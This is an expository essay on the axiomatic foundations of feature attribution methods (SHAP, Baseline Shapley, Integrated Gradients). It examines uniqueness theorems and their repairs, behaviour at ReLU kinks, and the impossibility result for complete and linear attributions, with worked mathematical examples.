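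The two kinds of averaging give the same game when the features are independent, but in most real data the features are dependent. It is also not always clear which kind "SHAP" refers to. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional averaging, while their KernelSHAP algorithm estimates them by sampling the absent features from the marginal distribution. Two correct applications of the Shapley formula can therefore give different answers about whether a feature the model ignores matters, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine which answer to use.

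The effect can be large. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function $y^2$, which ignores a second feature $x$, and a population in which both features equal 5 in one very rare case and are otherwise 1 or 2. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare case, so each gets half of the 22.5 points by which that case's output exceeds the average.

They also use this population to argue that conditional averaging violates linearity, but I find that example less convincing because the discrepancy comes from changing the set of players. They compute the scores for $y^2 + x$ with both features as players, but the scores for $y^2$ and $x$ with only one player each. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25, its score for $y^2 + x$.

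Kumar and colleagues show that this choice is awkward. Suppose the credit game above came from conditional averaging, and someone adds an exact copy of payment history as a third feature. The predictions stay the same for every real applicant, but income's score rises from 20 to about 23.3. History and its copy get about 13.3 each, less in total than the 30 that history had alone.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional averaging over the raw training data still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores, because every value became unique and any single feature was enough to identify the patient. This is partly an estimation problem, which smoothing the data reduces. But ignored features can get credit even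 without estimation error, as they do in the job example, where we know the distribution exactly.

Researchers disagree about whether the district should get any credit, and Kumar and colleagues report both views. Adler and colleagues think indirect influence is worth detecting, because a lender can discriminate through a proxy such as a neighbourhood. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) is subtitled "A causal problem", and I think that is the right way to see the question. Conditional averaging defines the wrong game for finding out what the model would do if someone changed one input and left the others alone, but it may define the right one for finding out what a feature reveals about the prediction.

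Marginal averaging has its own drawback, since it evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Sampling the third feature separately from the others produces impossible inputs, which the model learned little about in training. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so that the scores make the models look fair.

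### Additivity and models with interactions

Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom. They accept that it makes sense for additive models, where SHAP recovers each feature's own effect, but find the Shapley value much less informative for models with interactions. Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so only the full set of features has a nonzero value, which the features share equally. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though one is 100 times as large as the other.

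The example is a fair criticism of SHAP, but the problem doesn't come from additivity. The game is a multiple of a single unanimity game, so efficiency and symmetry already force the equal split. The difference between 10 and 0.1 disappears earlier, when averaging turns the model into a game.

Additivity matters when a game mixes separate and joint effects, as the credit example does. Dividing the joint 20 points in proportion to what each feature achieves alone would give income about 16.7 in total and history about 33.3. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy on this game, but it violates additivity, which requires the joint part to be divided the same way whatever the separate parts are.

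There are several replies to the charge that this restriction is meaningless. Hart suggests reading the axiom in terms of averages. If one of two equally likely games will be played, a player's value beforehand is the average of its values in the two games. This reading applies to a bank that assigns applicants at random to one of two models, whatever interactions the models contain. The ensemble reading in *Asymmetric Shapley values* doesn't require additive models either. Young's theorem offers a different reply, since anyone who accepts strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency on all games must also accept additivity.

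These replies show that additivity is meaningful for models with interactions, but I don't think they make it compulsory. Someone explaining a single network, with no ensemble or lottery involved, could still prefer the proportional split. They would also have to give up strong monotonicity, because income's score would then depend on more than income's own contributions.

### Axioms about models

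Symmetry also means different things for games and models. For example, the two features of $x_1^2x_2$ are interchangeable in the single-baseline game at $(1,1)$ but not in the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state their axioms directly for models. They prove, under some technical conditions, that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance (units and zero points do not matter) and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity is the cost-sharing axiom from Redekop's example, and IG does not satisfy it in general.

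The proof again depends on auxiliary functions. It changes units so that the baseline is zero and the input is non-negative, then adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing in every feature. The sum and the linear function are then both cost-sharing problems, for which economists had already proved uniqueness. By linearity, the model's scores are the sum's scores minus the linear function's. This argument works for models with bounded slopes. People often use SHAP to explain decision trees, but the argument fails for them because no linear function can cancel a sudden drop in the model's output.

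The same reduction works for IG. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the theorem singles out IG instead of Baseline Shapley.

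## The uniqueness of Integrated Gradients for neural networks

Most uniqueness claims for IG, including the one that uses proportionality, began as theorems about cost sharing. Several of these claims were false because researchers applied the theorems to a larger class of functions without adjusting the axioms. Repaired versions now exist, but each needs extra axioms, and they don't cover some inputs to networks with kinks.

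### Sharing the cost of a project

Suppose several towns share a water system, and $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is its cost when town $i$ demands $x_i$ units. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proved that every method of dividing this cost that satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity follows a path from zero demand to the actual demands and charges each town for the rise in cost due to its own growing demand. The method may average over many paths, but it must use the same paths for every cost function.

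In attribution, the path $\gamma(t)$ runs from baseline to input, and the score of feature $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

IG uses the straight line. The Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths, each of which moves one feature at a time.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) set out the exact conditions of Friedman's theorem. The cost of zero demand is zero, the slopes of $f$ are continuous, more demand never lowers the cost, and no town's share is negative. The paths are monotone, meaning no demand shrinks along them. These conditions are reasonable for towns, since supplying more water doesn't cost less and nobody should be paid for using it. Other cost-sharing theorems also explicitly assume non-negative shares, such as the theorem for whole-number demands in Moulin and Vohra's (2003) *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*.

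Friedman's theorem leaves the choice of paths open, and Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1999) shows how further axioms narrow it. Scale invariance and proportionality give the rule behind IG. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity instead give weighted averages of the paths that move one feature at a time, such as the Shapley value. A third pair of axioms gives serial cost sharing. So even for towns, the choice between IG and its rivals depends on which axioms one prefers.

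### The 2017 claim

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of would show whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model or an unnatural test input. They argued that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They cited Friedman for the claim about path methods, remarking that a cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with the baseline at zero.

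The position of the baseline doesn't matter, because shifting the coordinates can move any baseline to zero. The other differences matter more. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, its slopes can jump, and completeness requires negative attributions when the output falls.

### Paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues refute the claim about path methods with $f = x_1x_2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. Their path goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the way up. Increasing $x_1$ then raises it to 1, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1, and decreasing $x_2$ lowers it back to 0, so $x_2$ gets $-1$.

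This method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but it gives a feature a negative score for $x_1x_2$. No average of monotone paths could do this, because $x_1x_2$ never decreases on the unit square when either feature increases. Friedman ruled out such counterexamples by assuming that scores are non-negative for non-decreasing functions, but the 2017 argument left that assumption out.

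The same path gives worse results for $f = x_1(1-x_2)$. Only $x_1$ differs between the endpoints, and the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the scores are $(0,1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues believed that completeness ruled this out. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it does for monotone paths but not for attribution methods in general.

The four axioms also don't limit the size of the scores. A path that circles the unit square $n$ times before following the diagonal gives $(\tfrac12+n,\ \tfrac12-n)$ for $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Adding symmetry excludes these loops, but the claim still fails, because five times the IG score minus four times the Shapley value satisfies all five axioms and gives $(\tfrac43, -\tfrac13)$ for $x_1^2x_2$.

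Sundararajan and colleagues don't require monotonicity in their formal definition of a path, so a defender could count all of these as path methods and claim that every method satisfying the axioms is an average over paths that may double back. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether this is true when the paths have bounded length. It is false for the class of all real-analytic functions. With two features, one counterexample adds the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ at the baseline to the IG score of $x_1$ and subtracts it from the IG score of $x_2$. This method satisfies all four axioms. But the functions $\sin(kx_1)\sin(kx_2)/k$ have slopes no larger than 1, so paths of bounded length give them bounded scores, while their mixed derivative at $(0,0)$ is $k$, which can be arbitrarily large.

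### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues turn Friedman's assumption into an axiom called non-decreasing positivity (NDP), which requires that no feature get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. On functions with continuous slopes, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

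NDP concerns only functions that never fall. To cover functions that rise and fall, the proof uses the same decomposition as Sundararajan and Najmi's proof for Baseline Shapley:

$$f(x) = \Bigl(f(x) + c\sum_i x_i\Bigr) - c\sum_i x_i.$$

Continuous slopes have a lowest value on a bounded box, so a large enough $c$ makes both parts non-decreasing. (If a feature's input value is below its baseline value, we first reverse the feature's sign.) NDP makes the scores for both parts non-negative, as Friedman's theorem requires, and linearity extends the theorem to $f$.

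For example, $f = x_1^2x_2 - x_2$ falls as $x_2$ rises. With $c = 1$, we write $f$ as $(x_1^2x_2 + x_1) - (x_1 + x_2)$. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $(\tfrac53,\tfrac13)$ for the first function and $(1,1)$ for the second. The difference is $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$, the same as applying IG directly to $f$.

Sundararajan and Najmi's proof did not assume NDP. They assumed that a linear method unaffected by changes of units would give non-negative shares in cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample with one feature, where the method assigns that feature $f(x') - f(x)$, the change in output with its sign reversed. This method violates completeness, so it refutes the reduction to cost sharing but not necessarily the uniqueness results built on it.

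NDP also makes the scores depend only on how $f$ behaves between the baseline and the input. If two functions agree there, their difference is constant on that box. NDP then applies to both the difference and its negative, so every score of the difference must be zero. The path through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ violated this requirement because it gave $x_2$ credit for values it had in neither the baseline nor the input.

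NDP is hard to object to for input features, but conductance, a commonly used extension of IG, violates it for hidden units. Conductance scores hidden units by following their values as the input moves along the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that those values need not follow a monotone path. Suppose that one unit rises steadily as $h_1 = t$, another rises and falls as $h_2 = 4t(1-t)$, and the rest of the network multiplies them. Raising either unit while holding the other fixed never lowers the product, yet the scores are $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$. The negative score may be informative to someone who wants to know what $h_2$ did along the path, so NDP isn't an obvious requirement for hidden units.

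### Paths that bend

The other half of the 2017 argument, that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry, fails for a different reason. Symmetry applies to two features only if they have equal input values and equal baseline values. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) constructs a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in others, so it satisfies symmetry but differs from IG.

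Some of their curves double back, although they meant all of them to be monotone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner version in which feature $i$ moves as

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\,t^{(x_i-x_i')^2}.$$

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,\tfrac12)$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ follows $t$ and $x_2$ follows $\tfrac12t^{1/4}$, so $x_2$ rises mostly early in the path. This path gives scores of $(0.4, 0.1)$, while IG gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. The function is symmetric in the two features, but their input values differ, so the symmetry axiom does not require equal scores.

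Adding affine scale invariance fixes this. It requires that attributions not depend on the features' units or zero points, so we can rescale $x_2$ to make its value 1. The baseline is then $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$, so the features have equal values and symmetry applies. Any other input that differs from the baseline in every feature reduces to the same case. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, a monotone path keeps it constant. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that follows a single monotone path and satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.

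Even between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the proof needs a rich enough class of functions. For $x_1x_2$, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. A path that bends above the diagonal and then equally far below it gives equal scores, so using $x_1x_2$ alone does not rule it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore use a function that equals $x_1x_2$ where the path bends one way and is constant elsewhere. They build it from ReLU units, so it belongs to the class of ReLU networks but is not real-analytic.

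The result also assumes that the method uses the same path for every model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that instead adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and proves that this method satisfies symmetry. But $f$, $g$ and $f+g$ can each have a different path, so the scores for $f$ and $g$ aren't guaranteed to add up to those for $f+g$.

### Four ways to single out IG

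Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove the uniqueness of IG from each of four sets of axioms. In the table, "ReLU networks" means networks that combine real-analytic layers with ReLU or max functions, and the results cover these networks only where IG exists.

| Deciding axioms | Also required | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | A single monotone path | Real-analytic functions and ReLU networks |
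| Proportionality and affine scale invariance | Completeness, linearity, NDP | Real-analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Real-analytic functions; ReLU networks too if NDP is added |
| Shares in proportion to exponents, and continuity under Taylor approximation | Linearity | Real-analytic functions whose Taylor series converge between baseline and input |

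Instead of adding NDP, one can restate the symmetric monotonicity axiom using the slopes of short line segments between nearby points. These slopes exist even at a kink.

The last row is the least persuasive because its axioms nearly assume the answer. They assign $x_1$ two thirds of $x_1^2x_2$, then extend this rule to other functions by approximating them with polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this result for all real-analytic functions, but it fails for some of them. The activation function $\tanh$ is real-analytic, yet its Taylor series around 0 diverges at 2. The successive approximations to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ begin 2, −0.67, 3.6, −3.3. With only one feature, completeness makes these numbers the approximations' IG scores. The scores do not converge, so IG itself violates the continuity axiom on a single $\tanh$ unit.

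### Are the deciding axioms natural for networks?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend affine scale invariance with the example of a model that takes temperature as input. Converting the input from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, should not change the attributions. The argument is at least as strong for neural networks. People routinely rescale their inputs before training, and the attributions shouldn't depend on whether the rescaling counts as part of the model. In cost sharing, Friedman showed in an earlier working paper that scale-invariant methods are averages of scale-invariant paths.

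Affine scale invariance concerns changes to one feature at a time. Hidden layers raise a further problem because their activations are vectors that can be described in many coordinate systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that uses IG on hidden layers, proposes an axiom for this case in its post *Interpretability*. If the coordinates are rotated so that one of them points along the activation vector, that coordinate should get all the credit. The post presents IG as the only method that satisfies this axiom and the four from 2017.

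The argument starts from the uncorrected claim about path methods, so it needs NDP or a substitute. It also fails to rule out the Shapley value, which satisfies the axiom if it is recomputed in the rotated coordinates, because only one coordinate then differs from its baseline value. Excluding it would take a much stronger axiom, one requiring the same curve through activation space in every coordinate system. A commenter on the post also rejected completeness, doubting that any sensible method could satisfy it. The reply was that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions.

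Proportionality seems harder to defend at first. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible for investors sharing a return than for machine learning, where few models depend only on the plain sum of their features.

Combined with affine scale invariance, though, proportionality covers any function of a weighted sum, including every unit in a network's first hidden layer. If a unit computes $g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, then under the axioms each feature's share of the change in its output is proportional to $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, provided those amounts don't sum to zero. Dummy gives zero to features with zero weight. A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such units, so linearity gives its scores directly. This partly answers the worry about functions nobody trained, since the auxiliary functions are the network's own units. The shortcut doesn't work for deeper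 networks, because their later units aren't functions of a weighted sum of the inputs.

The same idea recovers the IG split of $x_1^2x_2$. For $(c_1x_1 + c_2x_2)^3$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the axioms give $x_1$ a score of

$$c_1(c_1+c_2)^2 = c_1^3 + 2c_1^2c_2 + c_1c_2^2.$$

Expanding the function itself gives $c_1^3x_1^3 + 3c_1^2c_2\,x_1^2x_2 + 3c_1c_2^2\,x_1x_2^2 + c_2^3x_2^3$. By linearity, the two expressions must match for all positive $c_1$ and $c_2$, so $x_1$ gets all of $x_1^3$, $\tfrac23$ of $x_1^2x_2$, $\tfrac13$ of $x_1x_2^2$ and none of $x_2^3$. The last result is an instance of dummy, which explains why the proportionality theorem doesn't list dummy as an axiom.

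Someone who prefers the Shapley value can still reject proportionality for a single unit. Consider $\max(0,\ 2x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The output rises from 0 to 2, and IG divides this increase in the ratio of the weights, giving $(\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$. Changing $x_1$ alone from 0 to 1 raises the output, while changing $x_2$ alone does not, which is a reason to give $x_1$ more than its proportional share.

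Symmetric monotonicity extends ordinary monotonicity by also comparing different features. Every average of monotone paths, including the Shapley value, satisfies ordinary monotonicity, so only the added comparison separates IG from the Shapley value.

That comparison makes sense for pixels, which share a unit, but less for age and income, where it compares a score per year with a score per dollar. It also ignores a difference between features. The axiom gives $x_2$ the same score in $x_1^2x_2$ as $x_1$ gets in $\tfrac13x_1^3$, because the slopes are equal. But raising $x_1$ in $\tfrac13x_1^3$ changes its own slope, while the effect of $x_2$ in $x_1^2x_2$ depends entirely on $x_1$: it is 0 when $x_1=0$ and 1 when $x_1=1$. A user who wants to know what happens when features switch on or off has no reason to treat the two cases alike.

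### Networks with kinks

Many networks use ReLU or max functions, which aren't differentiable at their kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG satisfies completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this condition isn't enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. IG would give its only feature a score of zero. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks are Lipschitz on a bounded box, but they may not be differentiable at almost every point of the path.

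Lundstrom and colleagues need a similar condition to extend their theorem about monotone paths to ReLU networks. Their proof uses smooth functions to bound the network's score for each feature $i$. If a smooth function's slope in feature $i$ is always below the network's, then the network minus that function never decreases as the feature increases, so NDP and the other axioms imply that the network's score is at least the smooth function's. Smooth functions with slopes above the network's give an upper bound. As the approximations improve, the two bounds meet, provided that almost every path in the average spends no time on a kink. The network's scores then come from the same average over paths as the smooth functions' scores.

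That condition excludes the earlier example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, where IG is undefined because its whole path lies on the kink. The Shapley value's two paths run along the edges of the square and touch the kink only at their endpoints, so the extension theorem covers the Shapley value for this function.

Small changes to the input can produce very different IG values. At $(1.01, 1)$, $x_1$ is the larger feature all along the path, so IG gives $(1.01, 0)$. At $(1, 1.01)$, IG gives $(0, 1.01)$. All the attribution moves from one feature to the other, even though the model's output is the same at both inputs.

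To handle points where ReLU has no derivative, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace it with softplus, $s_\alpha(z) = \ln(1+e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Since $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the approximation is $x_2 + s_\alpha(x_1-x_2)$. On the diagonal, its slope in each feature is exactly $\tfrac12$ for every $\alpha$, so IG gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

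Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the IG scores of softplus approximations converge to those of the original network, but again only if almost none of the straight line lies on kinks. At $(1,1)$ the limit exists, but the maximum itself has no IG scores there. The limit also depends on the approximation. If we replace $s_\alpha(z)$ with $s_\alpha(z + \ln 3/\alpha)$, the function still approaches the maximum, but its IG scores are $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$. Symmetry is a better reason to choose $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Swapping the features doesn't change the maximum, so any complete and symmetric method that gives scores here must divide the credit equally.

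Smoothing doesn't remove the sensitivity to the input, however. At $(1.01,1)$, the approximation with $\alpha = 100$ gives $x_1$ a score of about 0.63, and with $\alpha = 10{,}000$ about 1.00. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a general bound. If a feature's slope never exceeds $M$ in size, its range has width $w$, and the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, then its IG score changes by at most $M + wL/2$ times that distance. For the softplus approximation, $L$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the guarantee weakens as the approximation improves. (IG's sensitivity to small ripples in the model is a separate problem, since here only the input moves.)

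Economists have studied cost functions with kinks too. Haimanko (1999), in *Cost Sharing*, proved that exactly one method satisfies standard cost-sharing axioms on each of three classes of such functions, including piecewise linear functions. This suggests that an extension of IG could also assign scores at kinks, though we would again need to check the axioms on functions that can decrease.

The kinks of a piecewise linear network lie on finitely many hyperplanes, and a straight line that doesn't start on a hyperplane crosses it at most once. So IG can fail to exist only if the baseline lies on one of these hyperplanes. An all-black image is a risky baseline because all its pixels are equal, which puts it on the kink of every function that takes the maximum of two pixels. Software usually returns some gradient at a kink anyway, so a program may report scores without warning that they depend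 on how it breaks ties. Moving the baseline slightly makes the integral exist but doesn't settle how to divide the credit between the inputs. For the maximum at $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0.01, 0)$ gives $(0.99, 0)$, and the baseline $(0, 0.01)$ gives $(0, 0.99)$.

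## Why complete and linear attributions can fail on rich model classes

SHAP and IG differ on proportionality and demand monotonicity, but both are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity are enough to make attributions useless for some questions about how a model behaves near an input. Axioms that separate IG from the Shapley value do not avoid this problem, because the theorem applies to both.

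The theorem assumes only a narrow version of linearity, which ties the scores of an additive model to those of its summands. It therefore applies no matter how a method divides the credit for interactions.

### Reading an attribution as a test

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat an end-task like this as a hypothesis test. The user picks a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$, then chooses between two claims about the model's output when feature $j$ varies within $\delta$ of its current value and the other features stay fixed.

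Their theorem covers several tasks of this kind. In the spurious-feature task, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over the interval, as it would if an image classifier ignored a watermark. The alternative is that the output varies by a significant amount. In the recourse task, the user asks whether the average output is higher just above the current value than just below it.

The user sees the attributions $\Phi(f)$ but not the model. A test $h$ turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, and it may be any function at all. Let $H_0$ be the models in the class for which the null hypothesis is true, and $H_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Then

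$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in $H_0$, that the test correctly keeps the null hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models in $H_1$, that it correctly rejects it. These are guarantees that hold for every model in the class, whereas in medicine the same words usually refer to averages over patients.

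A perfect test has both numbers equal to 1. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $q$ has a specificity of $1-q$ and a sensitivity of $q$, which always add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any test based on its attributions,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

So no test can guarantee more than a biased coin does.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the interval the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough that a model with any given behaviour inside the interval can continue in different piecewise linear ways outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks meet this condition.

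Most of the proof consists of finding a model $f_0$ in $H_0$ and a model $f_1$ in $H_1$ with the same attributions $\phi$. The test uses only the attributions, so it rejects with the same probability $h(\phi)$ for both. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(\phi)$, so their sum is at most 1.

### Two functions with the same score

One feature is enough to build such a pair. Take the baseline 0, the input 1 and the radius 0.2, so that the user is asking about the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Both functions start at 0 and consist of two straight pieces:

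| Function | At 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = 0.375x + 0.625\max(0, x-0.8)$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $g(x) = 0.875x - 1.875\max(0, x-0.8)$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 0.5 for both functions. But $f$ rises throughout the interval and $g$ falls throughout it, so an applicant who sees the score of 0.5 cannot tell whether to raise the feature or lower it.

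Both scores are correct, because each output is 0.5 higher at the input than at the baseline. But each score measures the total change between the two points, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the input.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If $f$ stays the same from 0.8 onwards but starts at 2 and falls to 0.3, it still rises near the input, yet its score is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$. We can give the same local behaviour any score by changing the starting value.

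Adding more features does not help the user. Suppose we add the same function of a second feature, $k(x_2)$, to both $f(x_1)$ and $g(x_1)$. By the narrow form of linearity, $x_1$ still gets 0.5 in each sum, and $x_2$ gets the score it would get from $k$ alone. The two models then have identical scores for every feature, so a test that uses all the scores is no better than one that uses a single score.

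All these models are additive, so the theorem doesn't depend on how a method divides credit for interactions, the usual target of complaints about SHAP. It applies even to models for which all the methods discussed so far agree.

A network with two ReLU units can compute either $f$ or $g$ on non-negative inputs, so limiting the number of units would not remove the problem unless the limit were extremely tight. For this one question, a class containing only $f$ and $g$ already gives the bound. The theorem assumes a rich class so that it covers every question about local behaviour at once.

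### When the baseline is close to the input

With a baseline distribution, the score of a single-feature function is $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over that distribution. If part of the distribution lies outside the interval, changing $f$ there can shift the average by any amount without changing anything the user asked about.

A small part is enough, although the functions then have to be steeper. Suppose the baseline is 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. The score for $f$ is $0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.14$ and the score for $g$ is $0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = -0.04$, so the scores reveal the direction. But if $g(0)$ is $-1.8$ instead of 0, the score for $g$ is also 0.14. In that case $g$ has to rise from $-1.8$ to 0.7 between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.8$, a slope of about 3.1.

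If the whole baseline is at 0.9, this trick no longer works. The scores are 0.1 and $-0.1$, and for any other function the score equals the change in output between 0.9 and 1. With a nearby baseline, the score therefore describes local behaviour accurately, but it no longer explains how the input differs from a typical case.

Choosing the baseline to suit the question can also help when it isn't this close. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) build SHAP's reference data from counterfactuals, which are inputs that the model decides differently. A rejected applicant is then compared with accepted cases rather than with the population. On public datasets with models made of many decision trees, their variant beat existing methods on a score they designed to measure how well attributions support recourse. The result shows that the baseline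 matters for this purpose, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that the theorem rules out, because the model's output can still rise and fall between the applicant and an accepted case.

### What a limit on steepness still buys

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the theorem does not rely on extremely steep functions, since Lipschitz piecewise linear functions suffice. This is correct for the full theorem if the Lipschitz constant can be as large as the construction needs. If the user knows a particular bound on the constant, the scores carry some information.

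Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the output can never change faster than the feature. When the feature reaches 0.8, the output can have risen by at most 0.8 from its baseline value. If the function does not rise between 0.8 and 1, its score is therefore also at most 0.8. A score of 0.9 shows that the output rose by at least 0.1 on that interval, which rules out every function that is non-increasing there.

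A score of 0.5 leaves the direction open, because $f$ and $g$ both have slopes no larger than 1 in size.

This pair also shows how strict the theorem's measure of success is. Suppose a test's null hypothesis is that the function does not rise between 0.8 and 1, and the test rejects it only when the score exceeds 0.8. The test never rejects wrongly, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is 0 because the theorem measures sensitivity in the worst case, and the test never rejects for $f$, which does rise. The sum is 1, the same as for a user who never rejects anything, even though this test sometimes rejects and is always correct when it does.

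If a model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the baseline is a distance $d$ below the input, a score above $L(d - \delta)$ proves that the output rose over the last stretch of length $\delta$ before the input. When a classifier outputs a probability, the score of a lone feature cannot exceed 1, so with $d = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, no score can pass this threshold once $L$ reaches 1.25. A user who knows only that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most 100 therefore cannot tell from the score whether the output rose or fell over that stretch.

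Even the tight bound covers only one side of the input. The score depends only on the function between 0 and 1, so it does not constrain the function above 1, which is the side that matters to an applicant thinking of raising the feature. A function can rise with slope 1 all the way to the input, get the highest possible score of 1, and then fall. To draw a conclusion about the function above 1, we would also need to know that the slope cannot change suddenly at the input.

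### When the plain gradient does better

The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can distinguish a model whose output barely changes near the input from one whose output changes a lot, provided the model is continuously differentiable and the neighborhood is small enough. As the neighborhood's radius shrinks, the largest change in output within it, divided by the radius, approaches the size of the slope at the input. Comparing the size of the slope with a threshold therefore gives the right answer.

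How small the radius has to be depends on the model, though. For any radius fixed in advance, a rich class contains a smooth function that is flat very close to the input and steep beyond that. Its gradient at the input is zero, just like a constant function's. So the gradient would also fail if it had to give a guarantee for the whole class at one radius, as complete and linear methods must in the theorem.

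Günther and colleagues reach a matching result with a different measure of success. They prove that gradients are uninformative on the class of continuously differentiable functions, even if the slopes have a known bound, but become informative when there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

A limit of that kind makes the comparison with complete methods fair. Suppose the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of the feature, with the input still at 1 and the radius still 0.2. The user wants to know whether the output stays within 0.08 of its current value over this radius or somewhere moves by more than 0.16. Curvature can shift the output by at most 0.04 from the gradient's linear estimate, so the absolute slope at the input is at most 0.6 in the first case and more than 0.6 in the second. The gradient therefore correctly distinguishes the two cases for every function in the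 class.

Complete methods cannot do this on the same class. With baseline 0, they give both $x$ and $2x - x^2$ a score of 1 at input 1. But the right answers for the two models differ, because within the interval the output of $x$ changes by up to 0.2 and the output of $2x - x^2$ changes by at most 0.04.

Giving up completeness does not by itself prevent these failures. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call completeness "overly restrictive" and keep only linearity, but a method that gives every feature of every model a score of zero is also linear. The gradient does well here because it measures what the user asked about.

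### Is it the wrong question for SHAP?

One reply to the theorem is that nobody should expect SHAP values to provide information about slopes. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues this for additive models, where SHAP measures how high a feature's curve lies above its average, and calls gradient-like tests of SHAP "ill-posed" for that reason. In the example above, both curves have height 0.5 at $x = 1$, which doesn't determine either slope.

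The paper proposes following a feature's SHAP scores as that feature varies over its range and the others stay fixed. This works for an additive model because the scores trace the feature's own function, shifted by a constant, so the user can see whether the function is rising, falling or flat. As the paper acknowledges, this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the attributions at a single input.

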